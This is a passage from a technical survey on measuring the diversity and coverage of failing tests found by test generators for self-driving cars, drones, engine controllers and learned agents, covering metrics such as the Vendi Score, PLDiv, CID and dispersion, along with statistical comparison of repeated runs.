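The sum covers the nonzero eigenvalues, and the ordinary score is the limit as q approaches 1. Orders below 1 give more weight to rare items. For example, the set of nine and one scores 1.60 at order 0.5 and 1.90 at order 0.1. For image generators, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 to measure diversity. To detect duplication, they recommend an infinite order, at which the score depends only on the largest eigenvalue.

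Low orders also give more weight to the tiny differences between near-copies, which is a serious drawback when scoring failing tests. Ten failures with pairwise similarity 0.99 score 1.07 at order 1, but 1.64 at order 0.5 and 6.66 at order 0.1. At either low order, ten near-copies of one harmless failure outscore the set with the head-on crash. A tester could merge near-copies first, but that requires the kind of threshold the score was meant to avoid.

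### Changes that move the scores the wrong way

Mironov and Prokhorenkova show that the determinant and the Vendi Score both break monotonicity, the axiom that a set must score higher when its tests become less alike. (Both also fail the axiom about duplicates.)

For the determinant, they use three items with similarities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. If the similarities are a, b and c, the determinant is

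det S = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

This gives 0.278. Raising the first similarity, a, from 0.2 to 0.3 makes two of the items more alike, but the determinant rises to 0.312. It would keep rising until a reached bc, which is 0.42. The third item resembles both of the others, so when those two have little in common, the three vectors lie close to a single plane and the solid is nearly flat. Making those two more alike moves the vectors out of that plane.

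The Vendi Score example uses cosine similarity on three points on a circle. The second point is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is 1.4 radians beyond the second. Moving the third point another 0.1 radians away from both lowers the score from 1.941 to 1.916. The first and third points are more than a right angle apart, so their cosine is negative, and opposite vectors count as redundant in a score computed from eigenvalues. Two tests with a similarity of −1 have a Vendi Score of 1, the same as two identical tests.

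The Vendi Score can rise when two tests become more similar, even if no similarities are negative. If two tests have similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 to a third, raising the similarity between them from 0 to 0.1 raises the score from 2.11 to 2.16. The errors in these Vendi examples are only 1% to 2%, so they are unlikely to change the ranking of two very different sets of failures. They matter more for a generator that makes many small changes to its tests and keeps whichever raise the score.

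### Compression and distance entropy

Test set diameter needs no features or distances. Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Test Set Diameter*, measure how much a compression program such as gzip can shrink a set of tests, since it can store repeated material cheaply. If C(X) is the compressed size of the set X, they first compute

NCD₁(X) = (C(X) − min C(x)) / max C(X without x)

where the minimum and maximum run over the tests x in the set. The test set diameter is the largest value of NCD₁ for X or any smaller set of at least two tests within it.

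Suppose every test compresses to 100 bytes and copies take no extra space. Two tests with nothing in common score (200 − 100)/100 = 1. For five copies of each, NCD₁ is only (200 − 100)/200 = 0.5, but the set contains a pair that scores 1, so its diameter is 1. Nine copies of one test and a single copy of the other also have a diameter of 1. Adding a test, whether or not it is a duplicate, therefore cannot lower the diameter. This keeps duplicates from hiding rare failures, but ten unrelated tests also score no higher than two.

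The diameter can rise with the number of tests when they partly overlap. For example, if each test is 100 bytes long and the same 50 bytes appear in all of them, two tests score 0.5 and ten score 0.9. Longer tests also have more room to differ. Feldt and colleagues noticed that their procedure picked long inputs first, so they ran another comparison with all inputs within 10% of a target length.

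The method suits XML files, execution logs and other structured text, which Feldt and colleagues used as inputs in three of their four test programs. It suits road coordinates less well, because a compressor does not treat 0.0199 and 0.0200 as nearly equal.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2016) proposed distance entropy in *Measuring the Diversity of a Test Set With Distance Entropy*. The measure applies entropy to the distances between tests, so testers can use it without access to the program's code or its past runs. In their experiments, when the distance between tests was well defined, it evaluated test sets better than simple diversity measures, with no higher order of computational complexity.

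### Entropy in a study of reinforcement-learning agents

Entropy can also measure how widely tests spread through the input space. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that had learned by trial and reward to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive a car up a hill and walk as a humanoid robot. Each test set the starting conditions, such as the cart's position and speed. The researchers estimated entropy from the distance between each test and its k-th nearest neighbour:

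H = ψ(n) − ψ(k) + ln V + (d/n) Σ ln εᵢ

Here n is the number of tests, d the number of input values per test, V the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and εᵢ twice the distance from test i to its k-th nearest neighbour. The digamma function ψ is close to a logarithm for large numbers.

The main results use k = 10. If a test has at least ten exact copies, its ε is 0 and the score falls to minus infinity. With fewer copies, this doesn't happen, so k sets how large a group of near-copies must be before the score drops sharply. On the humanoid robot, the testing method MDPFuzz scored −40.5 with k = 5 but 14.7 with k = 20, close to random testing's 15.2. MDPFuzz probably produced many small groups of near-copies, which were too small to lower the score much at k = 20.

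Every method generated 10,000 tests, and the researchers repeated each experiment 20 times. On the pole-balancing task, a search method called QD scored −4.35, compared with 0.21 for random testing. Lin and colleagues report that QD "demonstrates a low diversity but finds many failures". QD draws a group of candidate tests and runs the one with the lowest reward. Once it finds a failing test, it mainly alters that test.

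In the run the researchers plotted, QD missed failures in which the cart started near the left end of its range with almost no speed. They argue that more tests would be unlikely to reveal these failures, and that diverse testing helps avoid such gaps.

However, the entropy covers all 10,000 tests, most of which may have passed. Only 226 of 100,000 random tests of the pole-balancing agent failed, so 10,000 random tests would produce about 23 failures. QD's low score shows that it searched a small part of the input space, but not whether its failures were more alike than those of another method. Scoring only the failing tests would be impossible in many campaigns, because a set needs at least 11 tests for each to have a tenth neighbour.

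### PLDiv and gaps between groups

Ba, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Dataset Diversity from a Geometric Perspective*, take a score from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies how shapes connect. Their score, PLDiv, follows groups of tests as they merge:

1. Start with each test as a separate group and a distance threshold of 0.
2. Raise the threshold, and join any two groups that contain a pair of tests within it.
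3. Each time two groups merge, treat one of them as having ended. Record the threshold at which it began, bᵢ, and the threshold at which it ended, dᵢ.
4. Stop when one group remains, and calculate

PLDiv = ¼ Σ (dᵢ − bᵢ)²

Every group begins at 0, so each term is a squared merging distance. Failures at 0, 0.5 and 1 on the bend scale merge at distance 0.5 both times, which gives ¼(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.125.

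Ba and colleagues present proofs of four properties of the score. For a fixed number of tests, it is lowest when all the tests are identical and highest when they are equally far apart. Adding an exact duplicate doesn't change the score, because the duplicate merges at distance 0, and the order of the tests doesn't affect it either.

The fourth property is monotonicity, but their proof covers only the case in which every distance grows by the same factor α, which multiplies the score by α². The inequality in the main text contradicts this, since it has the score growing by a factor of more than α² when α is above 1. Lengthening any distance cannot lower PLDiv, because no groups then merge earlier. But it may leave the score unchanged, so PLDiv fails Mironov and Prokhorenkova's stricter version of monotonicity.

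The table applies three of the scores to sets of failures on the bend scale, with similarity defined as 1 minus the distance.

| Positions of the failing tests | Determinant | Vendi Score | PLDiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Nine at 0, one at 1 | 0 | 1.38 | 0.25 |
| Ten spaced evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.0000007 | 3.04 | 0.028 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 | 2.49 | 0.125 |

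Unlike the Vendi Score, PLDiv gives the lone failure at 1 full credit however many copies lie at 0. But it repeats the worst error of the average distance by ranking two piles of copies far above ten different failures. PLDiv squares the distances, so one gap of length 1 counts nine times as much as nine gaps of length 1/9 combined. Adding the straight-road failure at 0.5 also halves the score. Only the Vendi Score rises when this failure is added, and only the Vendi Score clearly ranks the evenly spaced set first.

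These results fit poorly with those of Ba and colleagues, who made eight pairs of artificial point clouds and judged one cloud in each pair to be more diverse. PLDiv ranked the clouds the same way in all eight pairs, and the Vendi Score did so in seven. However, the clouds differed in features such as rings, bridges and holes, and none contained piles of exact copies.

### Uses and computing costs

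Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, compared 21 diversity measures on simulated data and on sentences from Wikipedia. They built sequences of 10,000-item datasets in which one of three things increased: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread across them, or how different the categories were. They then checked whether each measure put the datasets in the right order.

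No measure did best on everything. Su and colleagues advise against the average pairwise distance and recommend Graph Entropy as the best single choice, followed by the ordinary Vendi Score. The logarithm of the determinant ranked the simulated datasets perfectly by how different their categories were, but its rank correlation fell to 0.24 on the sentences.

This benchmark favors measures that rise when items are spread more evenly. Because of that same property, a set with nine failures of one kind and one of another has an effective number of only 1.38. The benchmark is a sensible guide for testers who want to know whether a generator keeps producing the same failure, but less so for testers looking for a rare, dangerous one.

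| Score | Best suited to | Steps for n tests |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | Choosing a fixed number of tests from a larger pool, after removing duplicates | About n³ |
| Vendi Score | Comparing how many kinds of failure two generators produce, and how evenly | About n³, or d²n with d features per test |
| Test set diameter | Text, logs and other data with no obvious distance | About 2ⁿ exactly, n² approximately |
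| Nearest-neighbour entropy | Thousands of tests with a few numerical inputs | About n² |
| PLDiv | Finding wide gaps between groups of any size | About n², less with approximation |

The d²n figure applies when the similarity of two tests is the dot product of their feature vectors. Distance entropy is not in the table. It mainly requires a distance measure that testers trust.

Computing time matters mainly for very large sets. Ba and colleagues timed the scores on image data with the distances or similarities already calculated. For 40,000 images, the Vendi Score took about 30 minutes, PLDiv just under eight and an approximate version of PLDiv about two. For 5,000 images, the Vendi Score was faster, at 1.6 seconds against PLDiv's 5.4. For a campaign with 31 failing roads, a determinant or a Vendi Score takes only about 30,000 steps, far less work than simulating one more road. The exact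 test set diameter is the exception, because computing it requires compressing every subset of the tests.

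## Comparing test generators over repeated runs

A diversity score describes one set of failing tests, but a test generator rarely produces the same set twice because it uses random numbers to pick its first roads, alter old ones or train a neural network. A single run can therefore make a generator look better or worse than it usually is. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* reports that the organisers of the lane-keeping competition ran every tool several times "to account for the stochastic nature of the tools".

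Repeating an experiment many times can take days. Peltomäki and Porres repeated most of their experiments 50 times, but they repeated those on the lane-keeping car only 20 times. With five curvature values per road, each repetition of WOGAN took almost four hours to train and more than two hours to generate and simulate a sample of 300 roads, so all 20 repetitions took about five days.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2024*, by Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, describes simulating each drone test five times because the simulated flight can vary. Repeating a test shows how reliably it fails, but not whether the generator would find similar failures if it were rerun with a different random seed.

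### Runs without a failing test

Researchers usually compare test generators over repeated runs by scoring each run and averaging the scores. Peltomäki and Porres count a run without failures as 0, so their overall mean equals the falsification rate (the share of runs with at least one failing test) multiplied by the mean score of the successful runs. A generator can raise this overall mean by finding failures in more runs or by finding more varied failures in the successful ones.

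Their results for a requirement called AFC27 show how much this matters. The system under test controls the air-fuel mixture in an engine. From one to five seconds after a sharp rise or fall in the throttle, the error in the mixture must stay below 0.008. The table's last row, calculated from the paper's figures, is each overall mean divided by the falsification rate.

| | Random sampling | WOGAN |
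|---|---|---|
| Falsification rate | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Mean diversity over all 50 runs (standard deviation) | 2.7 (1.5) | 2.2 (4.8) |
| Mean diversity over successful runs | 3.0 | 5.2 |

Random sampling ranks first if empty runs count as 0, but WOGAN ranks first if they are excluded. The paper attributes WOGAN's low falsification rate to the neural network that predicts each test's robustness, which was inaccurate for tests close to failing. The rate rose to 0.96 when the researchers sampled WOGAN's generator without using this network as a filter. Reporting only successful runs would have hidden the low rate.

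The differences in mean score don't firmly support either ranking. The reported standard deviations imply that the scores of WOGAN's 21 successful runs have a standard deviation of about 6.2, larger than their mean, so a few runs must have found many failures while most found very few. The gap of 2.2 between the two means for successful runs is only about 1.6 times its standard error, and the gap of 0.5 between the overall means is less than one standard error.

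Random sampling is probably the better choice here for a tester with time for only one run, because WOGAN found no failing tests in 29 of 50 runs. WOGAN is more attractive to a tester who can run it repeatedly and wants an occasional large set of failing tests.

Dividing the mean number of failing tests by the falsification rate is unreliable when the mean is rounded and close to 0. On the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, random sampling found one failing test in each of 3 runs and none in the other 47. The mean and the falsification rate are both 0.06, so the result should be 1, but the paper rounds the mean to 0.1, which gives 1.7.

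Leaving out failed attempts can also distort comparisons of things other than diversity. In the 2026 SBFT competition for ordering self-driving tests, Aryan and colleagues gave the only entrant, ITEP4SDC, an average score of 0.79 for finding failures early, against 0.50 for random order. The organisers point out that the 0.79 covers the 5,941 test suites that the tool ordered and excludes 35,659 that it did not. If a tester used random order whenever the tool failed, the average would be about 0.54.

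### Cluster counts and ratios

The AFC27 figures, like the 451.4 for the automatic transmission, appear to be plain cluster counts, although the paper defines the score as the ratio of clusters to tests. The researchers have published the data behind their tables, so a reader could check this.

The count and the ratio can rank generators differently. A run with one failing test has a ratio of 1, while a run with 100 failing tests in 20 clusters has a ratio of 0.2. A generator that finds exactly one failure in every run has a mean ratio of 1, the maximum, but its mean count is also 1, the minimum for a generator that always finds a failure.

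On AFC27, the ratio would have carried almost no information about diversity. Nearly every test in the samples formed its own cluster, so each successful run would have scored close to 1. The mean over all runs would have been close to the falsification rate (0.90 for random sampling and 0.42 for WOGAN).

### Comparing equal numbers of failures

Cluster counts favour generators that find many failures, while ratios favour those that find few. Researchers can reduce both biases by comparing the same number of failures from each generator, as Sorokin and colleagues did for language-model applications. Ecologists call this rarefaction and use it to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

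Suppose a run found n failures, with nⱼ of them in cluster j. If a tester draws m of the failures at random, the expected number of clusters among them is

E(m) = Σⱼ [1 − C(n − nⱼ, m) / C(n, m)]

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. The fraction is the probability that the draw misses cluster j completely.

For example, suppose generator A finds 100 failures, with 81 in one cluster and one in each of 19 others, while generator B finds ten failures in six clusters. In a random draw of ten of A's failures, the large cluster is almost certain to appear and each small one has a 10% chance, so the expected number of clusters is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. B therefore has more variety per failure, although A found more clusters overall, 20 against six.

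If one run found a single failure and the researcher reduces every run to that sample size, all of them score 1. A better method is to fix a larger size, such as ten failures, and report the share of runs that reached it. On AFC27, where successful runs found only a few failures on average, very few runs would reach ten.

The 2024 drone competition came close to this method. The test suites ranged from one to 151 tests. Khatiri and colleagues evaluated at most 20 randomly chosen tests from each suite and reduced its score according to the share of tests with almost identical flight paths. Suites with fewer than 20 tests still had an advantage, since a suite with one test cannot contain a near-copy.

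### Pooling the runs

The mean number of failure clusters per run does not show whether different runs found the same failures. A generator that finds the same five clusters in each of ten runs has a mean of five, and its pooled runs also contain five clusters. Another that finds three new clusters in each of ten runs has a mean of three, but its pooled runs contain 30.

The mean indicates what to expect from one run, while repeated runs can achieve as much as the pooled total indicates. In the fuzzing experiment by Klees and colleagues, the runs together found nine bugs, but no single run found all nine.

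Counting pooled clusters requires clustering the failures from all runs together, but Peltomäki and Porres clustered each run separately. On the lane-keeping car with five curvature values, WOGAN's failures formed an average of 7.7 clusters per run, so its 20 runs together may contain anywhere from about 8 to about 154 different clusters. Pooled totals also grow with the number of runs, so a fair comparison requires the same number of runs for both generators and the same budget per run.

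### Distributions and significance tests

Peltomäki and Porres rank generators by their mean diversity on failing tests, without a significance test. For robustness, they use a stricter rule and count two generators as different only if their ranges, from one standard deviation below the mean to one above, do not overlap. Under this rule, random sampling (1.2 to 4.2) and WOGAN (−2.6 to 7.0) would tie on diversity for AFC27. WOGAN's range also describes its runs poorly, because a diversity score cannot be negative. A plot with one dot per run would show WOGAN's 29 zeros and few large values.

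The overlap rule can also miss real differences. On the lane-keeping car with five curvature values, WOGAN averages 7.7 clusters with a standard deviation of 1.4, and random sampling averages 5.3 with a standard deviation of 1.9, so the ranges overlap. But the gap of 2.4 is about 4.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. More runs reduce the standard error, which measures uncertainty in the mean, but not the standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs vary.

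For skewed scores with many zeros, a rank test such as the Mann–Whitney test is usually better than comparing means. It ranks the runs of both generators together by score and checks whether one generator's runs tend to rank higher. Empty runs share the lowest rank, so a few very large scores cannot outweigh them.

An effect size shows whether a difference is large enough to matter. One such measure is the probability that a randomly chosen run of one generator scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the other. On AFC27, random sampling finds a failure and WOGAN finds none in about 52% of possible pairs of runs (0.90 × 0.58), and the reverse happens in about 4%.

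Falsification rates need a separate test, and Fisher's exact test suits small counts. It gives a p-value far below 0.001 for 45 successful runs against 21 on AFC27, and 0.24 for three against none on the F-16. The F-16 result supports the paper's conclusion that random sampling's advantage on that system was not important.

The unit of analysis in all these tests is the run. A run with 30 failures has 435 pairwise distances, but they all come from one random seed. Treating them as 435 independent results would make chance differences look significant. Testing many requirements creates a similar risk. Peltomäki and Porres compare the generators on 16 requirements. Without a correction for the number of tests, 16 independent tests at the 5% level have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive.

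### Random samples as a baseline

A diversity score of 0.52 means little without something to compare it with. Peltomäki and Porres compare the score of each generator's sample T with that of a uniform random sample R of the same size:

L(T) = D(T) / D(R)

They call this ratio the "diversity loss", although a higher value means less loss. They describe the loss as negligible from 0.98 to 1, small from 0.75 to 0.98, moderate from 0.50 to 0.75 and large below 0.50. On the F-16, WOGAN scored 0.520 and random sampling 0.922, so the ratio is 0.56, a moderate loss.

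Both F-16 scores cover all 1,500 tests in a sample, passing and failing. WOGAN found no failing test on the F-16 in any of its 50 runs, so its score of 0.56 measures only the variety of its passing tests. The researchers do not calculate a diversity loss for failing tests.

The paper calls the random sample's score an upper bound for an ideal generator, which would draw uniformly from the tests below some level of robustness. This bound is rough at best, because the failure region may be much smaller than the input space. Suppose 300 random roads form 50 clusters, but the failing roads fit into only ten. A generator that covers the whole failure region evenly with 300 failing roads would still have a ratio of only 10/50 = 0.2, a large loss on the paper's scale.

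A generator can also exceed the ceiling, because random tests sometimes land close together. On the F-16, the printed similarity formula treats two tests as different if any of their three scaled coordinates differs by more than 0.05. A regular grid could hold 64,000 tests that all differ from each other, so it is easy to choose 1,500 that all form separate clusters. They would score 1, giving a ratio of 1/0.922 = 1.08.

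A fairer baseline would contain only failing tests. If a tester samples the input space uniformly and discards every test that passes, the rest are a uniform sample of the failure region, which is what the ideal generator should produce. This can be slow. About 2.6% of random roads failed in the 2022 lane-keeping experiment, so collecting 31 failing roads would take about 1,200 simulations, or at least ten hours at 30 to 40 seconds each. Researchers who have already run random sampling many times can pool its failures without running more simulations, then compare them with an equal number of failures from the other generator.

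### Competitions in 2025 and 2026

At the 2025 ICST competition for choosing self-driving tests, Birchler and colleagues reported "curvature diversity", described as the mean of each selected road's curvature profile. Taken literally, this measures how sharply the roads bend, so copies of one tight bend would score higher than a mixture of gentle and tight ones. The code may calculate something else. The tool DRVN selected only one road from at least one suite, and its minimum score is exactly 0, which would make more sense for a measure of spread than for a mean.

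The organisers saw no clear difference in diversity between the tools. The tools' average scores over 36 test suites ranged from 0.030 to 0.040, with standard deviations of about 0.01. But CertiFail, which had the lowest average, scored 0.009 below random selection. That gap is almost four times the standard error of the difference, so a significance test would probably have found that CertiFail scored lower. The 2026 SBFT competition for ordering self-driving tests measured running time and how early failures appeared, but not diversity.

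The final ranking in the drone competitions depended partly on diversity. Each test places obstacles near a planned flight and counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Shrinah and colleagues described the scoring rules and recalculated the results for three missions, including their own generator.

In 2025, a tool's rank for failures counted for 75% of the result and its rank for diversity for 25%. The diversity score was the average Jaccard distance (1 minus the overlap) between the obstacle areas of each pair of tests. The printed formula divides by the number of tests instead of the number of pairs, which could make the score negative, but the published scores all lie between 0.18 and 1.

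Diversity had enough weight to put TGen-UQ, which had two critical tests, ahead of PALM, which had 40 among its 60 evaluated tests. TGen-UQ scored 13 points overall and PALM scored 15, where lower is better. TGen-UQ submitted five or six tests per mission, and its diversity ranked first on two missions and second on the other. PALM's obstacles overlapped heavily, and its diversity ranked sixth on every mission. PALM's failure ranks were only slightly better than TGen-UQ's, because the failure score also favours short flights with few obstacles.

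A tool did not need to rank first in diversity to win. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025) describes the overall winner of both 2025 drone competitions. In the recalculated results, that tool ranked third or fifth out of seven for diversity.

In its call for the 2026 competition, ICST asked for "diverse and effective tests". The weight of failures fell to 50%, with 25% each for input and output diversity. Input diversity is the product of two factors. The first is the total area that the obstacles cover, counting overlaps once, divided by the average area of an obstacle. For forty obstacles of equal size, it is 40 if none overlap and 1 if they all coincide. The second is 1 + CV, where CV is the standard deviation of the obstacle areas divided by their mean. Output diversity is a nearest-neighbour score, the average distance from each flight path to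 the most similar other path.

The table shows the recalculated 2026 results, with ranks for the three missions in order.

| Generator | Critical tests among those evaluated | Input diversity ranks | Output diversity ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 2, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 3 |
| Shrinah and colleagues | 58 of 60 | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 4, 4 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 3, 2 |

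Shrinah and colleagues' generator had the most varied obstacles on every mission but some of the least varied flights. They suggest that its obstacles were small and close to the planned path, so the drone needed only slight detours, though they did not test this explanation.

Both diversity scores include tests that were not critical. On the third mission, Surrealist ranked second for output diversity even though it had no critical tests. TLQD's flights were by far the most varied, but about two-thirds of the evaluated ones were not critical, so its first-place ranks do not show that its failures were varied. Shrinah and colleagues ran their generator only once for each mission and budget, so their results do not show how much its ranks would change with another random seed.

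The organisers have released the test suites and scoring details in *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026), so other researchers can recalculate the diversity scores using only the critical tests.

### What to report

A comparison of test generators should include:

- the number of runs, the simulation budget for each, and the number of failing tests in every run, including zeros
- the falsification rate, and the mean diversity with and without empty runs
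- the exact formula, similarity measure and threshold, and whether the score covers all tests or only failing ones
- diversity at equal numbers of failures, and the number of clusters in the pooled runs
- a plot of the scores from individual runs, with an effect size and a significance test that treats each run as one result
- the failing tests themselves, so that others can apply a different score

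## What a score shows about failures not yet found

A diversity score depends only on the failures in the set, so it stays the same whatever other failures the system has. Suppose a test campaign finds five roads on which a car fails, with bends spaced evenly from 0 to 0.2 on a scale where 0 is the sharpest left bend and 1 the sharpest right. If the car fails only on bends between 0 and 0.2, the campaign has covered the failure region well. If the car also fails between 0.7 and 1, the campaign has missed 60% of the region. The average pairwise distance between the five roads is 0.1 in both cases.

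Spread can also rise while coverage falls. Two failures at 0 and 0.2 have an average distance of 0.2, twice that of the five roads, but they leave a much wider gap. To measure coverage, a tester has to compare the failures found with the whole failure region, which is usually unknown.

### A generator that samples all failures uniformly

Peltomäki and Porres describe an ideal test generator that samples uniformly from all failing inputs. Equally large parts of the failure region would then receive equally many tests on average. This requirement excludes a generator that repeats one failing test forever, even though its failure rate is perfect.

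Anyone can check a single failing test by simulating it. Checking that a generator is uniform would require either a map of the failure region or another ideal generator for comparison. Peltomäki and Porres consider their systems too complex for either, so they measure the diversity and robustness of the tests, because an ideal generator should produce diverse tests with low robustness. For robustness, they report the first and third quartiles.

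A generator can do well on both measures and still miss half of the failures. Suppose the failure region has two separate parts of equal size, and the generator samples one evenly but never samples the other. All its tests fail, and they may form many clusters. A researcher would notice the problem only if they already knew that the full region should produce about twice as many clusters.

Even the ideal generator can miss a small piece of the failure region. If a piece makes up 1% of the region, a sample of 31 failures has a 0.99³¹, or about 73%, chance of missing it.

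Whether tests are uniformly spread also depends on how the tester encodes them. Suppose the car fails on all bends with a curvature between 0.03 and 0.07. A generator that is uniform in curvature puts half of its tests on bends with a curvature above 0.05. The tester could instead encode the same bends by radius, which is 1 divided by the curvature and ranges from 14.3 to 33.3 metres. The bends with a curvature above 0.05 have radii below 20 metres, so a generator that is uniform in radius puts only 30% of its tests on them.

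### Coverage Inverted Distance

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, measured coverage on two systems with few enough inputs to map the failure region approximately. Their measure, Coverage Inverted Distance (CID), works as follows:

1. Divide the range of each input into equal steps and form a grid of all combinations.
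2. Run the system on every grid point and keep the points that fail. These form the reference set Z.
3. Run the test generator separately and collect its failures in a set A.
4. For each failure in Z, find the distance to the nearest failure in A.
5. Average these distances.

With Euclidean distance, this gives

CID(A, Z) = (1/|Z|) · Σ min ‖z − a‖, summed over all z in Z, with the minimum over all a in A

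A lower CID is better, and 0 means that the generator found every failure in the reference set. Suppose the reference failures lie at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 on the bend scale. If a generator finds the failures at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the distances from each reference failure to the nearest one found are 0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, so its CID is their average, 0.35. A generator that finds only the failures at 0.1 and 0.9 has a CID of 0.067.

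The score must use the distance from each reference failure to the nearest failure the generator found. If it used the distance from each of the generator's failures to the nearest reference failure instead, a hundred copies of one reference failure would get a perfect score.

Adding a failure cannot worsen CID, because the nearest distances can only shrink or stay the same. A larger test set therefore has an advantage unless its extra failures are copies, although Sorokin and colleagues describe CID as independent of test set size.

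CID is an average over the reference set, so it can hide a missed region that contains only a small share of that set. In the paper's illustration, there are two regions of failures and each contains a substantial share, so the omission raises the score noticeably. A test set that covers one region well and misses the other has a CID of 0.237, compared with 0.163 for a set with a few failures in each region and 0.084 for a set that covers both well.

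A region with few reference failures has less effect on CID, because CID is an average over all of them. Suppose 95 of 100 reference failures lie in one region and five in another. If a generator's closest failure is 0.05 away from each of the 95 but 0.6 away from each of the five, its CID is 0.0775. A generator whose closest failure is 0.08 away from each of the 100 has a slightly worse CID of 0.08, although it found both regions. Reporting the largest distance alongside the average would show the difference (0.6 against 0.08).

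The grid can also miss a region that fits between its points, and CID would then not penalize a search for missing that region. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

### Experiments on parking and digit recognition

One of the two systems was an industrial automated parking system in a simulator. As the car drove to its space, a hidden pedestrian stepped into its path. The tests varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian started walking. A test failed if the car came too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast. The researchers used three versions of this rule, from mild to strict.

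The other system was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The tests were images of a 5, made by slightly distorting 20 originals. A test failed if the network's confidence in some other digit exceeded its confidence in 5 by more than 0.5, 0.7 or 0.95, depending on the rule.

The researchers compared random search with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm, and OMOPSO, which moves a swarm of candidate tests through the input space. NSGA-II and OMOPSO optimise for several goals at once, such as a small distance to the pedestrian and a high speed. They favour Pareto-optimal tests, which no other test beats on one goal without doing worse on another.

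Sorokin and colleagues argue that this preference limits coverage. When two goals are plotted against each other, the best trade-offs form at most a line, while the failures fill an area. An algorithm that converges on the line leaves most of the area unexplored. This argument concerns where the search ends up, but the experiments also counted every failure found along the way.

To promote diversity, another version, NSGA-II-D, rewarded tests for their distance from an archive of earlier tests and replaced the weakest tests with random ones, much as STELLAR-D does. Each method ran ten times, with 2,000 tests per run for parking and 1,000 for digits. The table gives the average CID for parking, where the grid had 25 values per input, or 15,625 points in total.

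| Failure rule | Failing grid points | Random | NSGA-II | OMOPSO | NSGA-II-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 558 | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.106 | 0.153 |
| Stricter | 90 | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.326 | 0.243 |
| Strictest | 62 | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.451 | 0.313 |

Random search had the best average coverage under every rule, for both digits and parking. It was significantly better than NSGA-II and OMOPSO in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was NSGA-II under the strictest parking rule, where the difference could have been due to chance.

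In one parking run under the mild rule, NSGA-II found 429 failures and random search found 89. NSGA-II's failures lay close together, while those from random search were spread over most of the region that the grid had identified. Counting failures would have ranked NSGA-II higher, even though random search covered more of the region.

The diversity mechanisms helped NSGA-II, but not enough to beat random search. For parking, they closed 49%, 57% and 75% of the gap between NSGA-II and random search under the three rules, an average of about 60%. For digits, the paper reports 43.7%, and its abstract gives the mean for the two systems, 52.1%. Random search was still significantly better than NSGA-II-D under four of the six rules and did not differ significantly from it under the other two.

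Random search did well because its failures, like those of the ideal generator, are a uniform sample of the failure region. But it also produces many passing tests, so it works only if failures are common enough. About 3.6% of the parking grid failed under the mild rule, so 2,000 random tests should contain about 70 failures. Under the strictest rule, 0.4% failed, so 2,000 tests should contain about eight.

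Peltomäki and Porres found three failures in 75,000 random tests of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. With a budget of 2,000 tests, random search would usually have found none and so covered nothing. Guided search also did better in the parking experiment when the goal was to find a single failure. NSGA-II found its first failure after an average of 1.5 to 4.5 iterations, depending on the rule, compared with 5 to 10 for random search.

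Few systems allow this kind of experiment. The paper gives the parking grid's simulation time as 43 hours in one passage and 86.8 hours in another. A grid with 25 settings for each of a road's five curvature values would have about 9.8 million points and, at 30 seconds per simulation, would take more than nine years. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend CID for developing search algorithms rather than for judging test campaigns. For slower systems, they suggest replacing the simulator with a fast approximate model, or trying the algorithm on mathematical test problems.

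Earlier studies that measured only the spread of the tests got conflicting results for random search. Sorokin and colleagues cite one in which random search produced more diverse lane-keeping tests than NSGA-II, and another in which a genetic algorithm found more varied failures than random search in Baidu's Apollo software.

Later work has mostly compared methods without mapping the failure region. In the STELLAR-D experiments, random search reached about the same share of failure clusters as the best diversity-guided version. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* reports failure rates up to ten times those of random testing when models answered questions about scenes inside a car, and up to five times when they wrote captions. These rates show that guided search can find failures much more efficiently, but they are not good evidence of coverage,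 because a search can find many failures that are clustered together, as with the 429 parking failures.

### Dispersion

Testers can put a limit on what they have missed without knowing the failure region. Dispersion is the distance from the most isolated point in the input space to its nearest test:

δ(T) = max over x in X of min over t in T of d(x, t)

X is the input space and T contains all the tests, including those that passed. If a campaign tests bends at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the point farthest from any test is 0.55, in the middle of the largest gap. Its nearest tests are 0.35 away, so the dispersion is 0.35.

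If the failure region contains a ball with a radius larger than δ, at least one test must have failed, because the centre of the ball is within δ of some test and that test therefore lies inside the ball. In the example, the tests would have found any unbroken range of failing bends longer than 0.7. If all five passed, any failures lie in ranges no longer than that.

No diversity score for the failing tests gives a guarantee like this. But the guarantee is weak when a test has many inputs. However well a tester chooses 300 roads, each described by five curvature values, some possible road will differ from every tested one by at least 16% of the range in at least one value. Halving that figure to 8% takes 2⁵, or 32, times as many tests.

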